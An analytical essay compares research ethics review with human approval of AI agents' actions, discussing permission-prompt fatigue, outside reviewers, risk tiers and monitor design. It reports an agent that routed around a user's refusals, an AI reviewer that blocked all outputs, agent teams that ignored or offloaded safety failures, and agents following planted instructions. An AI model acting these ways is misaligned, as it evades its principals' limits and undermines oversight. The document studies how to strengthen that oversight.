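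A thorough investigation can uncover failures in a review board's work, but it takes a lot of staff time. In 2021 OHRP learned that a participant in a study of a treatment for depression and reduced mobility at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Its investigators found failures in how the institute's board reviewed research, and the office stopped all HHS-funded clinical research there. Lisa Buchanan, who then led the office's compliance division, said that the case took up 60–70% of the division's time, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The division had only three or four people, by GAO's count, and could not have handled a second case of that size at the same time.

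OHRP may also have a conflict of interest, because it belongs to the department that funds much of the research it oversees. In 2017 the department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found that the office appeared to act independently of the funding agencies and the institutions. Its staff shortage has been a more obvious problem.

### The cuts of 2025 and the position in late 2026

That shortage became much worse in 2025. HHS ended its advisory committee, SACHRP, on 31 March. In June, Steinbrook wrote for the consumer group Public Citizen that OHRP had shrunk that spring to about ten employees, when full staffing would be about 40. Klote's dismissal took effect on 18 July, after a months-long fight to reverse it.

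Two of Klote's projects would have addressed gaps in the evidence about boards. The NIH had agreed to pay for routine audits of research it funds, but the official who made the promise retired and the plan stopped. The Department of Veterans Affairs had agreed to pay for someone to organise experiments on Common Rule requirements, including single-board review. That agreement still needed signatures when Klote left, and she told Defino she did not know what had happened to it.

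OHRP's caseload also fell, from ten active cases in the first quarter of the 2025 fiscal year to two in the last, according to its *DCO Activity Data*. In the following quarter it had three, all prompted by allegations. Meanwhile, complaints about research on people rose from 25 to 47 a quarter. The office can resolve complaints without opening a case, so it may not have ignored them, and the decline in investigations began long before 2025. But an office with three open cases and no routine inspections is unlikely to discover a careless board that nobody has complained about.

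In mid-2026 OHRP still had ten employees, and its policy, compliance and education divisions had lacked directors for about a year, according to PureSource News. It had not visited the New York State Psychiatric Institute, although a December 2024 agreement required a visit within a year. An HHS spokeswoman said the office "remains fully engaged and capable". The office does continue some of its work, and that spring it introduced a shorter version of the form in which institutions promise to follow the rules, according to its *April/May Newsletter* (2026).

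Much of Washington's attention has meanwhile gone to making trials faster, cheaper and easier to join, as Schell described in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* in November 2026. One of the initiatives could also make trials safer by revealing dangerous side effects sooner. In two pilot studies with the drug companies AstraZeneca and Amgen, the FDA is testing whether it can receive trial data in real time. But that would not show whether a board should have approved the trial.

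Both plans for reforming boards would give more work to the shrunken federal office. Under the Institute for Progress's plan, a university could complain to federal regulators if it thought an outside board had approved an unethical study, and the study would stop until the regulators decided. The office has about ten people to handle such complaints along with everything else, so a plan meant to speed up research could leave some studies waiting longer than they do now.

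## Whether approving an AI's actions is like consenting to research

A review board reads the protocol for the arthritis trial before any patient sees the consent form, though it may read hurriedly and have a stake in whether the trial is approved. People who use AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, often approve actions that nobody else has examined. The agent describes its next action to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and the principal allows or refuses it.

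Suppose the owner of a furniture factory is responsible for its pension fund, which holds $8 million for 60 current and former employees. She asks an agent to cut the fund's fees and make it less likely to run short. The agent proposes closing four accounts, hiring a new manager and putting much of the money into bonds and interest-rate swaps, contracts that would pay the fund when interest rates fall. The plan has 140 steps, and most need her permission. She has never bought a swap. If she clicks "allow", no one can tell from the click whether she judged the plan, trusted the agent because its last ten suggestions worked, or wanted to finish work for the day.

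### Agents that do what their overseer would approve of

The AI researcher Paul Christiano once proposed that an agent base its decisions on approval. A goal-directed agent takes whatever actions best serve a goal, such as the fund's value in 2050, and it could do something terrible if the goal is badly stated. An approval-directed agent instead predicts how highly its overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives Christiano's more precise version, in which the agent picks the action that its operator would consider good "upon reflection".

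This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down in advance everything that matters about a pension fund. An agent that predicts the owner would be horrified by a trade won't make it, even if the trade would raise the fund's value. Christiano also expected mistakes to be milder, because an overseer who rated actions carelessly would get mediocre work rather than an agent working against her.

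A permission prompt is much cruder, because it records what the owner thinks now, not what she would think after an afternoon's reflection. Even reflection helps less as plans become harder to understand. An agent that depends on her approval can't use a plan unless she can see its merits, and it may well go ahead with one that has faults she can't see. If interest rates rose sharply, for instance, the swaps could force the fund to find a lot of cash quickly, and someone new to swaps might not think to ask about that.

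In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano describes an AI that defends its design for a particle accelerator with an "inscrutable argument about physics". Its overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up a large range of things the AI could do. The owner has the same choice about the swaps. If she refuses everything she doesn't understand, her employees' fund may keep paying high fees for poor protection. Christiano hoped that overseers would improve along with their agents, partly with the help of other AI systems, but the owner has only the prompt to help her decide.

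### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

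In a more informative experiment, the company hired 1,053 testers, who knew it only as a coding study, and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused six of the 116 it missed.

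Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that check. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, while the factory owner would presumably take more care with her employees' pensions. But low stakes can't easily explain why refusals fell during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

People seem to pay more attention to whole plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, although many of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger. The owner might read the restructuring plan carefully and then approve the trades without checking them.

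In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners similarly warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The Decoder reported that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

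Careful reading isn't always enough either. Federal law generally forbids a pension fund like the owner's from buying its employer's shares if they would then make up more than 10% of its assets, which is $800,000 here. Suppose the factory's shares are of a kind the fund may hold, and the agent asks each week to buy $200,000 worth. The first four purchases are legal. The fifth breaks the limit by taking the total to $1 million, or 12.5%, but its prompt looks exactly like the first.

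In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prompts help people notice this kind of problem. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt and decided on 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction in the user's original instructions. Some violations were visible in the request itself, while others depended on earlier steps.

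| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in plain words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

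Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with that statement, volunteers approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, and they probably had more reason to be alert than the owner would, since half of what they saw was forbidden.

The facts in these prompts came from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. More explanation from the AI itself may not help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays of an AI's advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

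The owner is more like the participants in another experiment than like a programmer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. One was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32%. But more than a third let the agent read private messages, and as many let it read recent bank transactions.

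### Experiments with wrong advice

Other experiments measure whether people accept an AI's answers. This isn't quite the same as permitting its actions, but the experiments show how having a fluent answer available affects judgement. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. About two-thirds of them could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles, chosen at random, correctly and the others incorrectly. People without the assistant got 46% right. Those with it got 71% right on the puzzles where its answer was correct and 32% where it was wrong. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Access to it also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points.

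The owner's equivalent of "I don't know" is to withhold her approval. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time. When people could ask for an AI's answer, which was always wrong, they declined 3% of the time. In a later experiment, paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones slightly raised the share of questions that people with AI declined, from 2% to 8%. Misremembering a film does no harm, though, and someone responsible for 60 pensions may find it easier to admit ignorance.

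Prompt feedback is a better remedy. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, when they were offered a small bonus and told immediately whether each answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the reliable adviser much more, and it persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that was always wrong. Without feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the reliable one did no better.

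The owner of a pension fund may not learn for 20 years whether the swaps were a good idea, and even then she won't easily tell a good plan from a lucky one. A difficult plan won't necessarily make her more cautious either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI's output more when it is harder to check.

### What approval has in common with consent

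The owner, like the patient in the arthritis trial, knows less than the party making the proposal. Many trial participants misunderstand the risks they accept, and volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study answered only 57% of comprehension questions correctly after reading the shortest prompts. Soft paternalism, which means protecting people from poorly informed choices, is therefore about as justified for the owner as for the patient.

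In both cases, the proposer also writes the explanation. The rheumatologist drafts her own consent form and wants to fill her trial, though a board would at least read the form before her patients did. An agent can mislead the owner without having a motive. If it has misread the fund's obligations, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. It may also follow instructions that someone planted in a document it read, and so serve a stranger while describing its work as routine.

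Fatigue is a major problem when people approve an AI agent's actions but a minor one when they consent to research, because the agent sends all its requests to the same person. The rheumatologist asks each of 200 patients once, so every form gets a fresh reader, and one suspicious patient can raise the alarm. The agent asks its owner 140 times, and she reads the last request with less attention than the first.

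### Whose risk it is, and how plans change

Edwards and her colleagues would let volunteers decide what risks to take because the danger is mainly to their own bodies. But if the swaps fail, a retired carpenter who never saw the prompt could lose part of his pension. Someone who rejects all paternalism can therefore support outside review of the owner's plan, since the review would restrict the owner to protect other people. The argument is much weaker when an agent is reorganising its principal's own photographs.

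This difference also means that a reviewer of AI actions shouldn't simply adopt the same scope as a research board. Boards focus on the people in the study and disregard the long-range effects of its results. A reviewer who considered only the person clicking "allow" would overlook effects on other people, such as the carpenter.

A protocol is also much more stable than an agent's plan. The rheumatologist generally has to go back to her board before changing her protocol, but an agent might find at step 60 that a bond fund has closed to new investors and choose one with higher fees. Refusing an agent's request doesn't always resolve the issue. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then continued another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

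The owner could approve the whole plan once, which some products allow, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). People seem to examine plans most carefully, but she wouldn't see later changes. If she had to approve every step, she would be shown the changes but would probably stop reading.

Ethics boards take weeks, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took 16 seconds with the shortest prompt. Much of this hurry comes from how the software works rather than from any urgency in the decision. Changes meant to last 30 years can wait a few days. A committee couldn't meet about each of 140 trades, but it could review the plan, or the few steps that would be hard to reverse.

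The comparison with research is weakest on expertise. A board can usually find a toxicologist who understands a new drug, but no available expert might be able to follow an agent's plan that combines swaps, tax rules and a forecast of how long 60 people will live. Experts also defer to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. NEJM Clinician summarises another trial, in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones.

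An outside expert who based an opinion on the agent's summary might therefore add little. But some checks don't require anyone to understand the whole plan. A bookkeeper can add up the purchases of the factory's shares and notice that the fifth breaks the 10% limit.

### The objection from the principal's authority

The owner could reasonably resent such a reviewer. She chose the agent, knows the factory, and is legally responsible for the fund. A stranger who blocks her plan replaces her judgement with his own, which is what Edwards and her colleagues dislike about ethics committees. If the money were her own savings and she fully understood the swaps, blocking the plan for her own good would be hard paternalism.

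But the money belongs to the fund, and her authority over it comes with duties to its members. The Department of Labor's *Meeting Your Fiduciary Responsibilities* says that people who run a pension plan must act solely in its members' interest, and that someone without the necessary expertise "will want to hire someone" who has it. It also says that prudence is about how a person reaches decisions, so it would be hard to call a 16-second approval prudent, however well the swaps turned out.

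The law also removes some choices. The 10% limit on holding an employer's shares and property (*29 U.S.C. § 1107*) applies even if the owner, the agent and all 60 members want more. With some exceptions, the fund may not lend the factory money either. Within these limits, she can still buy bonds or shares, hire or dismiss a manager, and accept or refuse the swaps. A limit on what an agent may propose would work the same way, much like a board's limit on what researchers may offer.

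This answers the objection only if the limits leave a real choice. A reviewer who rejected every plan but one would be running the fund. Case-by-case refusals also take more of the owner's authority than rules published in advance, because she can plan around a 10% rule but not around a reviewer's sense of what is too risky.

Some limits apply to an agent but not to the person it works for. The check in Claude Code's automatic mode should never approve certain actions, including sending a user's code or passwords to outsiders. Users who want to do this anyway can leave that mode or run the command themselves, according to Anthropic. A volunteer whom a board has excluded from a trial has no such option. But the option is worth less to people who depend heavily on their agents. The owner could place one trade herself, but probably couldn't carry out all 140 steps. When other people's pensions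 are at risk, there is also a good reason not to let her bypass the limit, and the 10% rule does not let her.

A principal can also set limits herself without losing any authority. Before the simulated day began, Yan had 35 of the participants set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could tell the agent to go ahead, to ask first or never to do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "never" rules blocked 31 of the actions that went beyond the user's request. The "ask" rules sent 199 such actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. These participants reported feeling about as much in control as those who had decided on every action, although they let more of the unrequested actions through.

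## Outside review of AI actions as a second safeguard

Like Yan's participants, the factory owner could tell her agent to ask before acting and then approve too much. Outside review would send some of the agent's requests to a person or system that had not proposed the action or been asked to permit it.

### Who could review, and when

An actuary, who estimates what a pension fund will owe its members, could read the swap contract before the owner signs it. A standing board could set rules for hundreds of small funds. An auditor could go through a year's trades, and a second AI system could check every trade as the agent proposes it. The actuary is likely to know the most about swaps but can't read 140 requests from every client. The second AI system can, but it may misread the fund's obligations in the same way as the agent.

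The timing of a review matters as much as the choice of reviewer. A rule that agents may move money between index funds but may not sign swaps takes one meeting to agree and covers thousands of actions. But the people who write it can't foresee every case, and might not think of an agent that buys the factory's own shares a little at a time. Reviewing each action separately lets the reviewer see its details, but every review takes time. An auditor can see how an action turned out, and the prospect of an audit may make people more careful, but by then the fund may not be able to get its money back.

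Research oversight combines these approaches. Federal exemptions cover whole classes of study, boards review individual studies, and inspectors check the work later. Nobody has built the same combination for AI agents, though several proposals and experiments cover parts of it.

### Committees, flags, vetoes and audits

One early attempt to borrow from research ethics concerned companies that experiment on their customers. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, the law scholar Calo (2013) pointed out that a university researcher needs a board's approval to experiment on people even if she wants to help them, while a company can use the same methods on thousands of people to profit at their expense. Calo imagined each large company having a small committee of employees from fields such as law and engineering. The committee would fast-track projects clearly intended to benefit customers and look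 harder at others, such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through commercials before demanding a refund.

He called this a thought experiment and did not want companies to copy IRBs, which he thought too slow for firms that have to move quickly and protect trade secrets. His sorting rule would work badly for AI agents. The owner's plan is clearly meant to benefit her employees, so it would go on the fast track, swaps included, even though the harm it could do if it went wrong matters more than its intent.

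Stanford University has tried something similar for AI research. Under the Common Rule, boards are supposed to disregard the long-range effects of a study's results, but Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a panel that reviews those effects. Researchers who apply to a large AI funding programme must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. At least two academics from different fields read each statement, and the programme releases the money only after the review.

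In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, sent 16 back for more work and eventually supported all of them. One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether the software would concentrate on the students least likely to drop out anyway. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students.

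In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because researchers from a third of the projects surveyed did not reply and nobody knows what the researchers would have done without the panel. Some had chosen the programme because of the review. The panel's influence also depended on timing, since it made its requests before the researchers received their funding.

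AI conferences usually raise ethical concerns after researchers have finished most of the work. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations can flag a paper for ethics review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) traced 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared in a new version. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, and another 153 had mainly changes in wording. Only 76 (17%) had new methods or procedures that addressed the concern, such as removing information that identified people.

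The sample leaves out accepted papers, as well as projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so flags may do more good than the sample suggests. But Nishi and colleagues read 25 of the review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. The next conference's reviewers may never learn of the earlier concern. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose past flags in confidence when they resubmit.

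Reviewers of an agent's requests also need to know about earlier refusals. If the actuary refuses a swap, the agent may come back with a different contract that carries the same risk, and a colleague covering for her may approve it. Attaching a log of refusals to every new request would prevent this, and it would be easier to enforce than disclosure by authors because the software can write the log itself.

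The Stanford panel can't block a project, because the funding programme kept the final decision. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) think that ethics bodies without binding power mostly produce documents. They propose committees that could veto the transfer or deployment of AI research, but not the research itself or its publication. A veto would require a credible risk, such as military use or surveillance of marginalised groups, and researchers could appeal.

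They model this on nuclear inspections, export controls and IRBs, which they write have "demonstrably constrained research harms". They give no data for that claim, and no American agency has ever measured how well boards protect people. In their mathematical model, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce without a veto falls as more organisations become involved, to about 13% with six. The model assumes that a veto makes the share 100%, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Examples such as the Zurich experiment on Reddit, where the researchers did not follow all of the committee's good advice, make a stronger case for binding power.

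Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The auditor must be competent in the safety of such models and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, so the auditor has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a commercial review board.

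*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a weak safety framework could therefore pass. The law the Illinois General Assembly passed also sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation of its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent could lose the owner's entire $8 million fund without coming near that threshold.

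None of these schemes reviews an agent's individual actions. Stanford's panel and the conferences review research, the proposed veto concerns how people use research, Illinois's auditors examine the companies that make models, and Calo's committees would review business projects. Automated checks like the one in Claude Code do examine individual actions, but the company that makes Claude Code also makes that check.

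### A committee that followed a changing plan

The closest precedent for reviewing the owner's plan may be an aid programme in Niger. In *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations*, Christensen, Grossman and colleagues (2025) describe working with the charity Mercy Corps to help young men migrate legally for work in neighbouring countries. The men received training and about $200 towards their travel. University boards reviewed the surveys, but judging the dangers of the journey was outside their remit. The researchers could not judge these dangers impartially, because they had helped design the programme and wanted to publish the results.

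They therefore appointed five outside experts on subjects such as migration and the politics of the region. The committee planned to meet every three months, and the researchers promised to tell it quickly if a participant died. One man died during the pilot. The committee met soon afterwards, concluded that the programme had not caused his death, and recommended a tighter procedure for health emergencies.

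In July 2023, weeks after the full programme began, soldiers overthrew Niger's government and neighbouring countries officially closed their borders. The committee started meeting every two weeks. The researchers sent people to watch the border crossings and agreed with the committee on four conditions that would end the programme, such as large-scale violence. By November many migrants were crossing into Benin by canoe, in full view of the border guards. Mercy Corps did not feel it could give the men tickets for a journey that included an unregulated canoe crossing. The researchers proposed that Mercy Corps give them cash instead, and the committee agreed.

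All this cost just under 1% of the project's budget. The same share of the pension fund would be $80,000, which would pay for many hours of an actuary's time. The committee could only advise, but the researchers had committed to explaining in their publications any decision that went against its advice.

The case shows that outsiders can keep up with a plan as it changes. It is less clear that they would stop a bad one, since the committee endorsed the researchers' main proposals and the only detailed account comes from those researchers. Even so, the committee's schedule would suit the owner better than 140 separate reviews. An actuary could read the whole plan once, and look again if interest rates jumped or the agent wanted to replace one of the funds.

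### Sorting an agent's actions by risk

Someone has to decide which actions need outside review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common arrangement for agents. The agent carries out routine, easily reversible actions and records them. For medium-risk actions, it sends the user a notification to read later. It waits for her approval before taking risky, irreversible or expensive actions.

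This looks much like exempt, expedited and full-board review, except that the same tired user is at the end of every path. The levels could instead determine when somebody else becomes involved:

| Level | Actions | Who decides | In the pension fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Small, easy to reverse and without effect on other people | The agent, which keeps a record for later checks | Comparing the fees of two managers |
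| Expedited | Moderate in size, or reversible at some cost | The principal and one outside reviewer, who may be an AI system and can send the request up a level | Moving $50,000 from one index fund to another |
| Full | Large, hard to reverse, or able to do serious harm to people who have no say | The principal and a specialist or small panel | Signing the swaps |

One serious answer should be enough to move an action up to closer review. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates agents on 12 dimensions, including how easily someone can undo their actions and how many people an error could affect. Such ratings are useful, but averaging the 12 scores could hide a serious risk on one dimension. For example, the swaps might look harmless on most dimensions even though they would commit the fund for 30 years.

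*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a more formal argument for treating irreversible actions separately. It concludes that detecting a harm afterwards is not enough if the harm is both irreversible and larger than an organisation is willing to bear. The agent must either lack permission for the action or send it through a separate path with its own authorisation. The swaps would therefore still need review, even after an excellent record on the first 100 trades.

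Sorting by size works only if someone keeps a running total, because the purchase that takes the fund past the 10% limit on the factory's shares is no bigger than the ones before it. A purchase that would break that limit shouldn't go to a reviewer, since no reviewer has the authority to waive it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking flat prohibitions first, then letting low-risk actions through, and asking a person only about the rest.

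The agent shouldn't choose its own level of review, for the same reason that federal guidance has someone other than the investigator decide whether a study is exempt. Letting the owner's habits set the level would also be unwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn to approve whatever a user always approves. That is fine for web searches, but if a user carelessly approved every share purchase for a month, the software would learn to stop asking about them.

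An AI reviewer also needs carefully chosen powers. In expedited review by an American board, a single member can approve a study but can't refuse it. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026), a paper on software that carries out scientific work, gives its AI reviewer nearly the opposite power. The reviewer can hold back a result that fixed rules would release, but it can't release one that the rules block. The same arrangement seems right for an agent that handles money, because a mistaken hold usually costs less than a mistaken payment.

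A reviewer that can only block actions may block all of them. In a pilot, the AI reviewer answered "uncertain" whenever particular optional checks had not run. One version of the system never ran those checks, so it released nothing, and the developers had to revise the reviewer's instructions.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose agents working for many pension funds propose 100,000 actions in a year, and 100 of these would do serious harm. The funds' owners miss 40% of the harmful actions, and an outside reviewer who looks at every action misses 30%. These figures are invented, but the owners' rate falls within the 24% to 55% range that Hossain and colleagues found.

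If the owners and the reviewer make mistakes independently, the chance that both miss a harmful action is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. Out of 100 harmful actions, the owners alone would let 40 through, and the reviewer would catch 28 of those. If the reviewer misses only actions that the owners also miss, the reviewer would catch just 10 of the 40, and 30 would get through.

The true figure will usually fall in between, because some dangers are hard for everyone to see. If the agents' summaries hide the problem in 20 of the 100 harmful actions, and the owners and the reviewer both rely on those summaries, both will miss all 20. For their overall miss rates to stay the same, the owners must miss 20 of the other 80 and the reviewer must miss ten. If those mistakes are independent, both will miss the same two or three of those 80 as well.

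| | Harmful actions that go through | Harmful actions that only the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| Owners alone | 40 | – |
| With a reviewer whose mistakes are independent | 12 | 28 |
| With a reviewer who relies on the same summaries | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| With a reviewer who misses only what owners also miss | 30 | 10 |

So it may be better to give a reviewer different information than to find a more accurate reviewer. In the third row, a reviewer who read the same summaries but missed 25% of harmful actions instead of 30% would stop only about one more harmful action. A reviewer who still missed 30% but worked from the contracts and bank records, and so made independent mistakes, would stop ten or eleven more. The risk of shared mistakes is also a reason to be cautious about using a second copy of the same AI model as the reviewer, since it may accept the same bad argument.

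The reviewer will also stop some harmless actions. If it wrongly stops 2% of the 99,900 harmless actions, that makes about 2,000 wrong stops a year. This is 71 for every extra harmful action caught if mistakes are independent, and 200 if they coincide as much as possible. If each wrong stop costs $100 in delay, catching one more harmful action costs about $7,100 when mistakes are independent. An owner would pay that to avoid losing $1 million, but not to avoid a payment she could reverse the next morning. People who see 71 false alarms for every real one may also start to override every stop.

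Sorting actions by risk greatly reduces the number of wrong stops. Suppose the full level contains only 5,000 of the 100,000 actions but 90 of the 100 harmful ones, and the independent reviewer checks only that level. The owners miss 36 of the 90, and the reviewer catches about 25 of those. The reviewer also wrongly stops 98 actions, or about four for each harmful action caught. Compared with reviewing every action, the funds miss about three more harmful actions but avoid 1,900 wrong stops.

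They also save a lot of work. At ten minutes each, reviewing 100,000 actions would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for eight people. If those eight reviewed only the actions at the full level, they could spend more than three hours on each and would presumably miss fewer than 30% of the harmful ones.

How many harmful actions the reviewer catches depends on how well the actions are sorted. If only 50 of the 100 harmful actions were sorted into the full level, the reviewer would catch 14 that the owners missed, half as many as by reading every action. Auditors could estimate how well the sorting works by examining a random sample of exempt actions each year, much as a tax office inspects some returns that look ordinary.

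Reviewers get tired, just as owners do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how many requests each reviewer handles in a given period. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The 30% in these calculations would no longer hold if the organisation took the easier course of letting reviewers read faster.

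### When each safeguard relies on the other

The calculations also assume that the owner reads as carefully as before once she knows that an actuary will look too. But she may read less carefully, and the actuary may assume that an owner who knows the business has already checked the basic facts. If each missed 65% of harmful actions because she trusted the other, and their mistakes were otherwise independent, 42 of the 100 would go through, slightly more than the 40 that owners miss on their own.

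There is now evidence in AI systems of what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to a single AI agent or to a team of nine agents running on the same model, with one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

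With three of the five models tested, the teams' software caught far fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The difference was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 with two others, and five or less with the remaining two.

Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients. When an agent in a team did notice, it was less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it or leave it to another agent. In a statistical analysis of all five models, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

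The pattern was weaker in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, and the agents' failure to check explained less of the difference. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not consistently bring teams of agents up to the standard of a single agent. They tried separate reviewing agents, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything, and they also told reviewers explicitly to consider the safety of the whole system.

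In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and made one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product, with permission to change any part of it. Averaged over the five models, sepsis software built this way caught about 32 percentage points more of the cases than the ordinary teams' software.

Unlike that agent, an actuary stands outside the team and can object to the plan but not rewrite it. Still, the experiment suggests how the owner should use her. If she receives one trade at a time and a request to check it, she is like the reviewers who made little difference. She would do better with the whole plan, the running totals and a written statement of what the fund owes its members. Her contract should also make her responsible for saying whether the fund could still pay its pensions if interest rates rose sharply, so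 that she can't assume the owner has worked this out.

An organisation can test whether an owner and a reviewer catch more errors together than either does alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting errors among the real requests and counting how many the reviewers find under their normal workload. To measure the combined effect, the organisation would send each planted action to both an owner and a reviewer, and count those that both approve. About 100 planted actions would be enough to distinguish a joint failure rate of 12% from one of 30%. The software would have to intercept the planted trades before they reached a bank, and neither person should know which trades were planted.
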